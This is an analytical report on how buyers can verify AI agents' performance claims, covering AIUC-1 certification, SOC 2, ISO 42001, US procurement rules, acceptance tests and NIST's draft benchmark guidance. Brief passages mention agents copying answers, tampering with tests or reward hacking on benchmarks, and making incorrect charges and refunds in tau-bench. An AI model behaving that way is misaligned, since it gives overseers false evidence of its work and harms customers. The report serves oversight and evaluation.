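UiPath, which sells office automation software, has documented its AIUC-1 certification in more detail than most companies, and it also helped write the standard. In November 2025 it announced that it had become a "founding technical contributor" to AIUC-1 and that Schellman, an American accounting firm specialising in IT compliance, would lead its audit.

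The first step is to decide which agents the certificate will cover. Companies with several agents typically start with the riskiest, according to *What is AIUC-1?* (Sigman, 2026), a guide by a manager at Schellman. UiPath's certificate covers its products Agents, Autopilot, and IXP, which extracts information from documents.

Sigman describes four further steps, which take most organisations about four to eight weeks. AIUC compares the vendor's existing safeguards with the standard, then helps the vendor fill the gaps. Next, it tests the agent against attacks and other difficult scenarios. Finally, the audit firm judges whether the evidence meets the standard.

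Vendors also fix the weaknesses found in testing before certification, according to *AIUC-1 Certification Services* by Sensiba, another audit firm. This should make the agent safer for customers, but they can't tell from the certificate whether the agent did well the first time or needed extensive repairs.

UiPath (2026) announced in March that it had received the certificate after outside evaluators tested its products in more than 2,000 risk scenarios. Schellman audited the controls, and the tests continue every quarter. The announcement does not include the number of scenarios the products failed, the severity of the failures or what UiPath changed as a result. It also gives no task success rate.

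The figure of 2,000 therefore measures how much testing was done, and customers can't use it to estimate how often an agent will fail in their own work. The scenarios tested for particular risks and were not a sample of anyone's work, the total covers three products, and UiPath has not published how many scenarios they passed. If an agent had passed 2,000 scenarios drawn at random from a customer's work, without one failure, the customer could be 95% confident that the agent's failure rate on that work was below about 0.15% (roughly 3 divided by 2,000).

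A buyer can reasonably conclude that UiPath submitted these products to outside testing, that an audit firm examined the safeguards, and that AIUC judged the result good enough for a certificate. That is useful to know about an agent that will handle payments or patient records, but none of it shows how often the agent processes invoices correctly. UiPath goes too far in *AIUC-1 certification*, a post for customers, when it says that this certificate and its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate together create "complete confidence". The post's narrower claim, that AIUC-1 shows the safeguards work when tested, is closer to what the process could establish.

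KPMG, one of the Big Four accounting firms, disclosed slightly more about its own certified agent, aIQ Capture, which interviews the firm's staff by voice to collect their expertise. CFO Dive reports that more than 900 technical tests found no critical or major vulnerabilities in the agent. This result leaves out minor faults and depends on how the testers graded severity. Aisha Tahirkheli, a KPMG principal, told CFO Dive that certification is evidence of rigour but does not eliminate risk.

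KPMG (2026) names Fin and Cursor among the other holders of AIUC-1 certificates. The AIUC-1 requirements give an auditor no reason to check Fin's resolution rate or Cursor's results on CursorBench. Fin's *AIUC-1 Certification* lists data leakage, hallucinations, unsafe tool calls and weak escalation to humans among the customer-service risks that certification covers, but does not list the resolution rate.

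Sensiba says that a certified company receives an audit report and the results of the technical evaluation along with its certificate. Buyers who want more than the certificate should ask the vendor for these documents, which could show how many tests the agent failed and on what criteria. The Cloud Security Alliance (2026), a non-profit that helped develop AIUC-1, has added the certificates to its public STAR registry, which makes it easier to confirm that a vendor holds one.

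### Who accredits the auditors, and how ISO/IEC 42001 differs

AIUC accredits the firms that audit against its standard. Schellman (2026) became the first in February 2026, and Coalfire (2026), a cybersecurity company, received provisional accreditation in May. Sensiba is also provisionally accredited, meaning its witness audit, which the accreditor observes, is under way. Other named auditors include the accounting firms BDO and Grant Thornton. In *AIUC Agentic AI Certification*, the British standards body BSI also offers an audit of operational controls, covering governance, policies and processes, but not the technical tests.

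ISO/IEC 42001 certificates have a more conventional chain of oversight, in which the certifier and the accreditor are separate organisations and neither owns the standard. National accreditation bodies, such as UKAS in Britain and ANAB in the United States, decide which firms are competent to issue accredited certificates. BSI holds accreditation from both and from their Dutch counterpart (BSI, 2026). A standard for certifiers, ISO/IEC 42006, was published in 2025 and covers their skills, independence, confidentiality and procedures, according to ICAEW's *New standard for firms certifying AI management systems*. UKAS has observed certifiers at work in Britain, the United States, China and India, and its first group of seven certifiers included BSI and Schellman.

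ISO/IEC 42001 certification covers the organisation rather than a particular agent. Auditors check how the organisation assigns responsibility, assesses risks, monitors its systems and corrects problems. The certificate lasts three years, with a surveillance audit each year. According to *ISO 42001 recertification*, a guide by the compliance software company Sprinto, auditors at recertification follow about 10 to 20 AI systems end to end to see whether monitoring and human oversight work in practice. For a customer-service agent, they would check whether the company tracks wrong answers and acts on them.

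ISO/IEC 42001 gives buyers better assurance that the auditor is competent and independent, while AIUC-1 gives them more direct evidence about the agent. Neither certificate verifies the agent's success rate. UiPath and KPMG hold both, as does Fieldguide (2026), whose agents do work for audit firms.

### SOC 2 and the AICPA's plan

A SOC 2 report gives an accountant's opinion on a company's controls over its information systems. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) writes the criteria (Umesh, 2026, *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update*). A Type 1 report covers whether the controls are suitably designed on a particular date. A Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period, usually several months.

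Every SOC 2 report covers security, and the vendor can add availability, confidentiality, privacy and processing integrity. Processing integrity is the closest to performance, because it concerns whether a system processes data completely, accurately and on time. In principle, a vendor could commit to a level of accuracy for its agent, and the accountant could examine the controls for meeting it. But a standard SOC 2 opinion covers the controls, not the accuracy itself. To give an opinion on a claim such as "resolves 80% of tasks", the accountant would need a different engagement with different criteria.

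The AICPA is updating SOC 2 and preparing a separate product for AI. Its proposed changes to the SOC 2 criteria are open for comment until 15 January 2027 (CPA Practice Advisor, *AICPA Proposes Update of SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria*, 2026). *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* (Bramwell, 19 October 2026) reports that the AICPA and AIUC have partnered on an assurance certification for AI systems and agents, which they describe as the first comprehensive independent review of the business risks of these systems. That description concerns risk, so it does not suggest that accountants will start checking benchmark scores.

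The Professions Cloud's *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (2026), a guide for accountants, describes the product as a combination of SOC 2 and AIUC-1 that has already launched. However, the AICPA's own magazine, *Journal of Accountancy*, says the product is in a pilot phase, with a full launch expected in early 2027.

Existing products give some idea of how the work might be divided. An accounting firm gives the SOC 2 opinion, an accredited auditor examines the AIUC-1 controls, and AIUC tests the agent. Schellman already does both kinds of audit, so a firm like it could probably collect the shared evidence once and leave the testing to AIUC. But the product will be more useful to buyers if the accountant also gives an opinion on AIUC's test results, because an accountant giving an attestation opinion has to follow professional standards on evidence and independence. If the opinion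 covered only the vendor's controls, those standards would not apply to the tests, and the buyer would still depend on AIUC for evidence of what the agent does.

### Do the large firms test performance at all?

The large accounting firms are entering AI assurance, but their public statements are mostly about trust and risk. In July 2025, CPA Canada's *Accountants play a critical role in building trust in AI* announced a joint paper with the AICPA on the profession's role. The announcement names PwC as a firm that already uses accountant-led assurance to address AI risks, which shows that such work exists but not that PwC has confirmed a vendor's success rate. BDO and Grant Thornton have joined AIUC-1 as auditors. KPMG, according to its own announcement, was a customer that had an outside party certify an agent KPMG had developed.

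BSI offers a service that is closer to a performance check, separate from its AIUC-1 work. The service, AI Performance for Large Language Models, tests a customer's deployed language model against defined, measurable criteria. BSI says it responds to demand for objective evidence that a model's output is accurate, relevant, safe and reliable. A company could use such a test to find out how many of its customers' questions a chatbot answers correctly.

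This would be better evidence for that company than a rerun of a public benchmark, because it concerns the company's own system and use. It is less useful to other buyers, whose questions and data differ. The service also tests language models, which are easier to test than agents. Still, it shows that a certification body can sell performance testing as a product, and that AIUC-1 did not have to focus on safeguards.

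### Insurance and Zeltser's reservations

AIUC's insurance business partly explains that choice. Lenny Zeltser, a cybersecurity executive, writes in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that certification enables a vendor to get the agent insurance that AIUC sells. The standard also prepares vendors for insurance claims by requiring plans for security breaches, harmful outputs, and hallucinations that cause customers substantial financial loss. It suggests involving insurers where needed.

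An insurer mainly wants to know how likely an agent is to cause an expensive loss. An agent that fails 40% of its tasks and always hands those tasks to a human gives the customer poor value, though probably no loss to claim for. An agent that completes 95% of its tasks but occasionally sends a large payment to the wrong account is a much worse risk. A policy that paid out whenever an agent fell below a promised success rate would give the insurer a reason to measure that rate, but AIUC-1 does not require anyone to measure it.

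Zeltser considers AIUC-1 useful evidence that somebody has tested agent-specific safeguards, but has three reservations. The most serious is that AIUC writes the standard, tests the agents, issues the certificates and sells the insurance. AIUC's founders reply that insurance gives them a reason to be strict, because losses on certified agents would cost AIUC money.

The strength of this reply depends on which losses the policies cover, up to what limit, and how much of each loss AIUC bears itself. If other insurers bear most of the cost, AIUC has less to lose from a lenient certificate. In its submission to the Financial Stability Board, AIUC discloses its commercial interest in outside assurance but gives none of these terms. A strong incentive would make AIUC careful about costly failures but would do little to make vendors' performance claims more accurate.

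The second reservation is about scope. Zeltser objects that AIUC-1 does not define "AI agent", so the vendor decides what counts as one and which product to certify. The vendor also chooses which tools and data flows to include. AIUC's later submission does not reply to Zeltser, but it partly addresses his objection by proposing a definition of an agent and recommending that an assessment record the model versions, prompts, tools and permissions it covers. A vendor can still submit its safest product and display the badge in marketing for the whole company.

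Zeltser's remaining concern is that vendors choose their own auditors, who compete for repeat business and may be tempted to promise a quick and easy audit. SOC 2 has the same problem. Accreditation is supposed to counteract it, but AIUC has to accredit the auditors for its own standard while also needing audit firms to offer those audits.

He advises buyers to find out exactly which agent, tools, model versions and data the audit covered, and to ask for evidence from the latest quarterly tests. He also recommends looking closely at the safety and society domains, where a vendor can satisfy some requirements with documents alone. AIUC similarly advises financial institutions that a provider's certificate does not by itself show that a particular use of an agent has the right configuration and controls, and that they should validate that use themselves.

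## What proof do buyers ask for?

US federal agencies mostly ask vendors for documents and for the right to test the product themselves. The two main memos on how agencies buy AI do not require a third-party report, such as one from an audit firm or an independent benchmark tester. Buyers can also protect themselves with a contract that makes acceptance or payment depend on the agent's results. This reduces their need for an outside verifier, as long as the contract specifies who measures the results and how.

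### The federal rules on evidence

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which sets management policy for US agencies, issued the main rules in April 2025. OMB's *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025) applies to contracts that agencies put out to bid from 30 September 2025, and to renewals after that date. It excludes the intelligence agencies, national security systems, and common commercial software in which AI is a minor feature, such as a word processor that corrects spelling.

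The duty to test varies with the stage of the purchase. During market research, agencies should seek demonstrations and tests in realistic conditions where practicable. When they compare bids, they "must, to the greatest extent practicable, test proposed solutions". This requirement is binding, but an agency short of time or staff could argue that a test was not practicable.

The rules for the contract itself are firmer. It must let the agency monitor and evaluate the product regularly, for example every quarter, and the vendor must provide the access and time for this. The agency must use data it has defined in its own evaluations. This data should be hidden from the vendor and as close as possible to what the product handles in use. In effect, OMB wants each agency to build a hidden test set from its own work, with tasks closer to the job than those in a public benchmark.

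An agency may instead let the vendor run the tests. It then has to watch the process closely and obtain results detailed enough for someone else to verify or reproduce, again if practicable. For an agent, the details would have to include the harness, the limits on time and tokens, and the result of every attempt. The memo does not list these, so the agency's staff need to know to ask for them.

OMB calls the agency's own tests "independent evaluations". In ISO's vocabulary they are second-party checks, because the agency has a user's interest in the product. That interest is mostly an advantage, since the agency will suffer if the product fails. But the results help few other buyers. Contracts are not allowed to stop an agency from sharing the vendor's test results internally, but nobody has to publish them.

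The second memo, OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), mainly requires agencies to collect documentation. It implements an executive order against ideological bias in large language models. Agencies must ask each vendor for its acceptable use policy, a summary document such as a model card, guidance for users, and a way for users to report bad outputs. OMB notes that model cards often include benchmark scores. An agency that wants more can ask for the vendor's own scores on accuracy, honesty, helpfulness or bias.

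No one has to check those scores, so a vendor can comply by handing over the same figures it uses in its marketing. An agency that buys through a reseller may struggle to get even the documents, because the reseller depends on the developer to supply them. The Department of Energy (2026) passed the requirements on to its contracting staff in May. The OMB memo expires in December 2027 unless extended.

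| | Vendor's test results | Buyer's own testing | Third party's report | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OMB, April 2025 | Allowed as a substitute for the agency's tests, if detailed enough | Required before award "to the greatest extent practicable" | Not required | Agencies |
| OMB, December 2025 | Model card or similar must be requested; further scores optional | Not required | Not required | Agencies |
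| GSA contract clause, October 2026 | Contractor describes its evaluation when it reports a harmful change | A right, not a duty | No such duty in the early draft | Contractors whose contracts include it |

### A contractual right to test the deployed product

The clause in the last row comes from the General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts that other agencies can use. An early draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), gave the government the right to run its own benchmarks at any time on the system "as deployed and configured for government users". It also required contractors to supply the interfaces for running those benchmarks automatically.

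Some scores, such as the o3 preview's, are for a product that customers never receive. An agency avoids this problem by testing the system its staff actually use, because the score then reflects that system's filters, settings and harness.

The draft also protected the test questions by classing the government's benchmarks and test data as government data, which contractors may not use to train models, and by not requiring the government to disclose them. A government can write this protection into a purchase contract, but when Anthropic's terms did not provide it, ARC Prize could only refuse to test Claude Fable 5.

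GSA issued the final clause after receiving more than 75 comments over the summer, according to *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026). The clause took effect on 19 October 2026 as a "class deviation", so it remains policy until GSA withdraws it or turns it into a formal regulation. *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an alert by the law firm Wiley, lists agentic systems among the products the clause covers. GSA intends the clause for its government-wide contracts, including the Federal Supply Schedule, as the law firm Alston & Bird noted of the previous draft.

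The government kept its right to run automated assessments. Their subjects, as quoted by Will, are bias, truthfulness, safety, unsolicited ideological content and "other factors determined by the Government". The list does not include task completion, although an agency could add it under the last item.

Qualifiers weaken other duties in the final clause. Zava (2026), in *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window*, reports that contractors now have to make "best efforts" to provide the testing interfaces. Before replacing a model, they must use "reasonable efforts" to let the agency try the new one alongside the old for at least 30 days, or 15 for a minor version. If another company makes the model and decides to retire it, the contractor only has to tell the agency within five business days and make best efforts to provide the successor as soon as it is available.

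A contractor must also notify the agency within seven days of identifying a change that makes performance materially worse. Because the period starts when the contractor identifies the change, a contractor that rarely tests its product will have few changes to report.

For agents, the clause requires a summary of intermediate actions, as far as the system records them. GSA acknowledges that such a summary does not faithfully explain the model's reasoning. It could show an agency which sources the agent consulted, but it can leave out the step in which an agent copied an answer or tampered with a test.

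### Whether agencies do the testing

Agencies have found these tests hard to carry out. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, interviewed officials at GSA and the departments of Commerce, Defense, Homeland Security and Veterans Affairs. Officials at all five said they had too little access to experts such as data scientists and software engineers. The team behind one Veterans Affairs project, Automated Decision Support, said it lacked the technical expertise to set effective criteria for choosing between vendors. Such a team would also struggle to judge whether a vendor's 80% figure came from a sound test.

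Agencies also commonly struggled with early testing and continuous evaluation. Biometric Update's *GAO warns federal AI procurement is repeating the same mistakes* attributes this to the variety of AI systems and the difficulty of assessing them. The interviews show that the problem exists in large, well-funded departments, but five agencies are not a representative sample, so we can't infer how often agencies buy AI without testing it.

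OMB's rule on testing before a contract is awarded uses the word "must", with a qualification, but GAO's summary says that agencies are "encouraged" to test. If the government's own auditor reads the rule as encouragement, contracting officers may well do the same.

Some buyers also acquire AI without specifying what it should achieve, so they have no agreed standard for deciding whether it works. For example, GSA bought software for tracking building maintenance, and the vendor added a customer-service chatbot that GSA had not asked for. GAO warns that buying AI this way, without contract terms for it, raises the risk of unexpected costs and of performance that declines over time.

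Officials who manage some of the most sophisticated systems told GAO that the quality of a vendor's services affects results more than the quality of its algorithms. If so, even a verified benchmark score for a model covers only the less important part of what the agency is buying. The Army's Project Linchpin, which builds AI infrastructure for the department, includes a separate contract for test and evaluation services.

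GSA also offers agencies USAi, a shared platform where staff can test models from different vendors before deciding what to buy. The platform includes evaluation tools, according to GSA. In March 2026, NIST's *CAISI signs MOU with GSA to boost AI evaluation science* (2026) announced that CAISI would help develop methods for measuring performance in the platform's real workflows. GSA says CAISI will also help choose and interpret benchmarks.

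This could ease the shortage of experts, because one well-designed method can serve many agencies. The agreement provides for guidelines and tools, but an agency still has to run the test and judge the outcome. It may also have to pay to use USAi. CDO Magazine reports that agencies have used it for free, but that GSA planned to start recovering its costs in fiscal year 2027, which began in October 2026.

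### British guidance

The UK government's procurement note on AI deals mainly with suppliers' use of AI to write their bids. The original 2024 version, described in Local Government Lawyer's *Government issues policy note on transparency of AI use in procurement*, suggests that buyers carry out proportionate due diligence and allow time for more bids. For purchases of AI itself, it refers commercial teams to existing guidance. The government reissued the note in 2025 as *Improving transparency of AI use in procurement* to fit a new procurement law, without changing the policy. Neither version has an equivalent of the American rule that agencies must test a product before buying it if they can. The government's newer note, *Protecting the UK's national security through public procurement* (2026), concerns security and supply chains.

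In March 2026, British buyers and vendors were still discussing which questions to ask when the trade association techUK held a half-day workshop for them. Its stated aim was to separate meaningful evidence about AI systems from the marketing language that "too often substitutes for it". A commercial lead from Crown Commercial Service, the government's central purchasing body, gave the keynote. Because techUK represents technology companies, it has no obvious motive to exaggerate the problem, so its admission carries some weight.

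### What companies are advised to ask for

A company buying an agent can ask for proof of its security and proof of its performance. A security questionnaire covers matters such as who can see the customer's data and how the vendor responds to a breach. The vendor can answer much of it with a SOC 2 report or an AIUC-1 certificate. Buyers who want verified performance ask how often the agent succeeds, on which tasks, and who besides the vendor has measured it. A vendor can pass the security review without having any verified performance results.

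The law firm Reed Smith advises companies choosing a vendor to request relevant benchmark information and to try several suppliers' products on real data. The trials are more useful, because benchmark information from the vendor is still the vendor's own claim. Reed Smith, whose lawyers advise on such purchases, also expects frameworks for validating AI claims, like the one from Stanford HAI, to quickly become best practice. This suggests that using them was not yet standard when the firm wrote.

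Zava, who writes about technology management, recommends that private buyers use the structure of GSA's clause in their next contract renewal. The buyer would run the old and new models on the same cases and compare acceptable answers, failed tasks, response times and the cost of each completed task. Few companies have the government's bargaining power, as Zava acknowledges, so a vendor may refuse.

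Timing can be a problem even when the vendor cooperates. Anthropic gave developers 61 days' notice that it would retire one of its Claude Sonnet models on 30 November 2026. OpenAI planned to shut down its Evals service, which customers used for testing, on the same day. A company that relied on both would have had to rebuild its tests while using them to choose a replacement model.

### Trials on the buyer's own cases

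In a trial, the buyer runs the agent on a sample of real cases and judges the results by its own standard. This shows whether the agent can do the buyer's work, which a vendor's benchmark score does not establish. The buyer needs no third party because it has no incentive to overstate the results to itself.

A small trial may be too imprecise to test the vendor's figure. Suppose a vendor claims 80%, and the agent resolves 150 of 200 enquiries drawn at random from the buyer's records, or 75%. The standard error is about 3.1 percentage points, so the true rate on this kind of enquiry could plausibly be between about 69% and 81%, and the buyer can't conclude that the vendor exaggerated. If the true rate were 75%, the buyer would need roughly 530 enquiries to have an 80% chance of detecting the shortfall at the usual 5% significance level. A call centre can easily find hundreds of cases to test,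 but a firm that wants an agent to prepare forty tax filings a year can't.

Another limitation of old enquiries is that they record how customers replied to a human, and those customers might have replied differently to the agent. A live pilot avoids this. The buyer sends a random half of incoming enquiries to the agent and the rest to staff, then compares how many customers in each group come back with the same problem. A pilot costs more, and some real customers will get bad answers.

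### Acceptance tests

An acceptance test makes the trial a condition of the contract. The buyer and vendor agree in advance on the cases, the scoring rule and a pass mark, so neither can change them after seeing the results. The buyer does not have to accept or pay for the agent until it passes.

The pass mark determines whether the vendor or the buyer bears the risk of an unlucky sample. Suppose the vendor promises an 80% success rate and the test uses 200 randomly chosen cases. If the pass mark is 160, or 80% of the cases, an agent with a true success rate of exactly 80% would fail almost half the time. The table gives the chance of passing at that mark and at a lower one.

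| Agent's true success rate | Passes if 160 of 200 required | Passes if 150 of 200 required |
|---|---|---|
| 85% | 98% | Over 99% |
| 80% | 54% | 97% |
| 75% | 6% | 54% |
| 70% | Under 1% | 7% |

With the lower pass mark, an honest vendor is unlikely to fail, but an agent five points below the promised rate passes about half the time. Testing more cases would reduce both risks. Retakes also give a vendor more chances to pass by luck. At the stricter mark, an agent with a true rate of 75% has about a 17% chance of passing at least once in three attempts on fresh cases, so the contract should limit retakes.

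An acceptance test covers only the version tested. OMB encourages agencies to require vendors to meet performance standards again before deploying a new version, or to return to the old version if the new one falls short. This is especially useful for agents because a vendor can replace an agent's model without changing the product's name.

### Payment for each resolved enquiry

Outcome pricing makes the buyer's bill depend on every result. Intercom charges $0.99 for each resolution by its AI agent, Fin. Intercom also defines "resolved" and counts the resolutions.

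Suppose a retailer receives 10,000 enquiries in a month and Fin counts 6,000 as resolved. The retailer pays $5,940. It then searches its own telephone and email records, and finds that 900 of those 6,000 customers contacted it again within a week about the same problem. Fin settled 5,100 enquiries by that stricter measure, so the retailer paid

$$\frac{\$5{,}940}{5{,}100} \approx \$1.16$$

for each one. If the contract had defined a resolution as no further contact through any channel within seven days, and had used the retailer's records for the count, the bill would have been $5,049. The agent's work is identical in both cases, and the $891 difference comes entirely from the definition and the choice of who counts.

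The retailer's definition isn't neutral either. Some customers who gave up will never call again, so their cases will count as resolved. Others may call back because of a late delivery that no agent could have prevented. The vendor would also be reluctant to let the retailer calculate its own bill. The two sides could settle this by having an accountant or another outsider check a random sample of disputed conversations each month, which would be a small and well-defined job for a verifier.

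Paying by outcome makes the vendor's advertised success rate less important, because the buyer isn't charged for most failures. But the buyer still loses staff time and customers when the agent fails, and the vendor has a reason to count doubtful cases as successes. The buyer may also pay for enquiries that customers would have resolved without the agent, such as by reading a help page. OMB tells agencies considering performance-based incentives to examine whether the measure reflects the outcome they want and whether they can measure a baseline. The retailer could get a baseline by withholding the agent from a random group of customers.

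### Performance warranties

In a performance warranty, the vendor promises a level of performance and accepts a penalty if the agent falls below it. The buyer doesn't have to verify the figure before signing, because a vendor that exaggerates will face the penalty. A warranty therefore partly replaces outside assurance, but it needs the same definition, count and sample as any other performance claim.

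The penalty also has to be large enough to deter vendors from overpromising. Suppose Intercom's competitor charges the retailer a flat $6,000 a month, warrants that its agent will resolve 60% of enquiries, and offers a 10% credit for any month when it does not. If the agent resolves only 50%, the retailer's staff must handle an extra 1,000 enquiries. At an assumed cost of $5 each, the shortfall costs the retailer $5,000 and the vendor $600. The vendor could therefore profitably promise 60% even if it expected to miss the target every month.

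Government contracts limit such penalties too. If the government terminates a contract for cause, GSA's final clause caps what the contractor owes for the cost of removing its system at 25% of the order's value, or $500,000 on a $2 million order. According to Will, the government can also suspend use of the model at any time. That may give a contractor a stronger reason to keep performance up than the capped payment does.

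## What are standards bodies drafting?

Standards bodies are mostly writing guidance on how to test AI and requirements for how organisations manage it. Fewer documents set rules for verifiers. None of the main published standards specifies what a vendor must prove before advertising an agent's success rate, although a US draft comes close to describing what a good report of that rate would contain.

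### NIST AI 800-2

The US draft is NIST AI 800-2, voluntary guidance on automated benchmark evaluations of language models. CAISI, part of the US standards agency NIST, released it on 30 January 2026 and took comments until 31 March. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the draft is mainly for technical staff at companies that develop or use AI and at outside evaluators, but CAISI also wanted comments from people who read test reports, such as procurement specialists.

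NIST's draft covers tests that software can score, both for agents and for models that only answer questions. Smith (2026), in *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices*, reports that the draft recommends these tests for structured, stable tasks with checkable answers, and less strongly where success is subjective or a person takes part. A coding benchmark fits this description well, but a live resolution rate doesn't because it involves real customers.

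The initial public draft of NIST AI 800-2 has nine practices in three stages. The Princeton group that measured agents' reliability asked for changes to most of the practices in *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026).

| Practice | What CAISI's draft recommends | What the Princeton researchers asked for |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 Define objectives | State how the result will be used and what ability it should measure | List reliability beside capability as a standard objective, especially for agents |
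| 1.2 Select benchmarks | Document what each benchmark measures, and whether directly or as a proxy | Check that it supports repeated runs and varied conditions |
| 2.1 Design the protocol | Weigh comparability, realism, cost and getting the best performance from the model | Add reliability as a design principle, with repeated runs and reworded tasks |
| 2.2–2.4 Build, run and debug the test | Track results and look for faults | Warn that wrong answer keys distort reliability measures more than accuracy |
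| 3.1 Analyse the results | Quantify the uncertainty | Separate the sources of variation and report the worst outcomes |
| 3.2 Share details and data | Consider publishing results for each task; release transcripts (an "emerging" practice) | Treat transcripts as a prerequisite for evaluating agents' safety and compliance |
| 3.3 Report qualified claims | Do not generalise beyond what the test covered | Warn that higher accuracy does not imply higher reliability |

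According to The Box Commons' *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026), the draft treats an agent's harness as a test setting, along with limits on tokens, time and cost and the conditions for stopping an open-ended task. The Box Commons campaigns for independent credentials for agents. These settings are much of what was missing from the invented claim "Our agent resolves 80% of tasks".

The design principles can conflict. Using one harness for every model makes results easier to compare, but each model may need a different harness to perform at its best. OpenAI and ARC Prize disagreed about this. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from NAAIMES, the international network of government AI institutes, offers a partial answer. It advises evaluators to score every model's output by the same rules, but to choose how far to standardise prompts and settings based on the purpose of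 the test.

The draft's advice on reporting may be weaker than buyers want. A vendor that considered publishing its results for each task but decided not to could still reasonably claim to have followed the advice. Nobody certifies compliance, so the vendor would decide for itself whether it had complied.

The document was still a draft in July 2026, when NAAIMES built its own guidance on it and linked to the initial public version. NIST has since renamed CAISI the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). CAISSI's latest draft, announced in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), is open for comment until 22 February 2027. Uplift studies measure how much an AI system improves what people can do, which is different from what a benchmark score measures.

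### What the commenters wanted

The Princeton researchers mainly wanted NIST to make reliability a theme of the whole document. They also asked for specific measures, including repeated runs of each task. The draft treats the number of runs mostly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty, but they argue that repeated runs should be a basic requirement, because a single run cannot show whether an agent fails on the same tasks every time. If it does, a customer can route those tasks to a person, which isn't possible when the failures are unpredictable.

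They also want claims to distinguish agents that assist a person from agents that work alone. An agent with 90% accuracy may be good enough if someone checks its work, but not if it acts unsupervised. They argue for publishing transcripts because final scores don't show what went wrong. In their tests on tau-bench, incorrect charges and refunds were the most common violation for every model, but they discovered this only by having a model audit the full records.

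Repeated runs can be expensive. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard's researchers skipped a browsing test because they expected it to cost $20,000. Five runs would have cost about $100,000, not including any rewording of the tasks. Terminal-Bench already requires five runs, so the rule is workable for a benchmark of 89 tasks. For expensive tests, evaluators could repeat only a sample of the tasks. The researchers are also asking NIST to adopt their own framework, which they had tested on a limited set of benchmarks, so the case for all twelve of their measures is weaker than the case for repeated runs.

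Eighteen civil society groups, led by the National Fair Housing Alliance (NFHA), asked for discrimination testing and for performance figures broken down by protected group. NFHA's *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026) draws on the alliance's own test of models that recommended homes, in which people checking the raw data found hallucinations and faulty prompts that the automated scoring had missed. The alliance also warned that the test would break if a vendor retired the model that acts as judge. A buyer repeating a vendor's measurement a year later could have the same problem.

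The Box Commons objected that the draft does not discuss certification or how often to repeat a test. A certifier needs a pass mark and independence, which a company testing its own product can do without. The group has an interest in certification, but the omission matters to anyone using the draft to check a vendor's claim. AIUC-1, the privately written standard for agents, requires repeated testing of safeguards but sets no pass mark.

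### How far a score generalises

NIST published a companion report on statistics, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (NIST AI 800-3), in February 2026. In it, Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) distinguish benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the benchmark's own questions, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on all similar questions. The two can have very different margins of error.

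Suppose an agent has a probability $p_i$ of passing task $i$, and the evaluator runs each of $n$ tasks $k$ times. If the tasks are a random sample of a larger population, the standard errors for benchmark and generalized accuracy are

$$SE_B = \sqrt{\frac{\overline{p(1-p)}}{nk}} \qquad SE_G = \sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{Var}(p)}{n} + \frac{\overline{p(1-p)}}{nk}}$$

where the bar means an average over tasks. $\mathrm{Var}(p)$ measures how much the agent's chance of success differs from task to task. For the earlier example of an agent that always solves 70% of tasks, never solves 10% and has an even chance on the rest, $\overline{p(1-p)}$ is 0.05 and $\mathrm{Var}(p)$ is 0.11. On 89 tasks, the standard errors in percentage points are:

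| Runs of each task | Benchmark accuracy | Generalized accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.4 | 4.2 |
| 5 | 1.1 | 3.7 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 3.5 |

Five runs cut the error by more than half when the aim is to learn whether the score will recur. They help much less with predicting performance on other tasks, which requires a larger benchmark. A vendor that quotes a margin of error should therefore state whether it applies to benchmark accuracy or generalized accuracy. According to NIST's summary of the report, two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. A vendor could thus correctly claim a lead on the benchmark without having shown a lead on that kind of work.

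Keller and colleagues recommend considering generalised linear mixed models, which statisticians commonly use in other fields. In a simple version,

$$\log\frac{p_i}{1-p_i} = a - d_i$$

where $a$ is the AI system's ability and $d_i$ is the difficulty of question $i$. The evaluator assumes that the difficulties follow a known type of distribution, such as the normal distribution, and estimates both from the results. When these assumptions fit, the method gives a more precise estimate of generalized accuracy than simple averaging does. Unusual difficulty estimates can also point to faulty questions.

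The team tested the method with 22 models on three benchmarks. Some models averaged about 83% both on word problems about tables and on judging whether arguments were logically valid. These averages did not show that the models gave more consistent results on each table question than on each logic question. All three benchmarks test question answering, so the evidence for using the method on agents is weaker. Tasks in an agent benchmark often share an environment, so one fault can affect all of them, which would violate the usual assumption that tasks vary independently.

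### Applying the draft to Claude Fable 5.1

Anthropic disclosed a good deal about its methods when it announced Claude Fable 5.1 in the second half of 2026. The table compares those disclosures with the practices in the draft.

| Practice | What Anthropic disclosed | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Describe the protocol | How it scored tasks that a safety filter interrupted | The rule varies: zero on OSWorld 2.0, but an Opus model finished the task on most other benchmarks |
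| Describe the tested system | Separate Terminal-Bench 4.0 scores for Fable 5.1 (55.8%) and the restricted Mythos 5.1 (60.9%) | Outsiders need Anthropic's permission to rerun the test on Mythos 5.1 |
| Check the set-up | Its scores for two older models on Terminal-Bench-Science, beside those on the public leaderboard | The 52.6% for Fable 5.1 is Anthropic's own measurement |
| Quantify uncertainty | A standard error for Terminal-Bench-Science | A standard error does not cover faults in the tasks or scoring |

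Anthropic does well on the draft's first concern because readers can find out how it treated interrupted tasks. But the different rules make the scores harder to compare, and a properly qualified claim would attribute most of them to Fable 5.1 with an Opus fallback rather than Fable 5.1 alone.

The percentages omit most of what practice 3.2 covers. They do not show which tasks Fable 5.1 failed, how many an Opus model finished, or whether any passes were reward hacks. An outsider would need the result of every task and the transcripts to find out.

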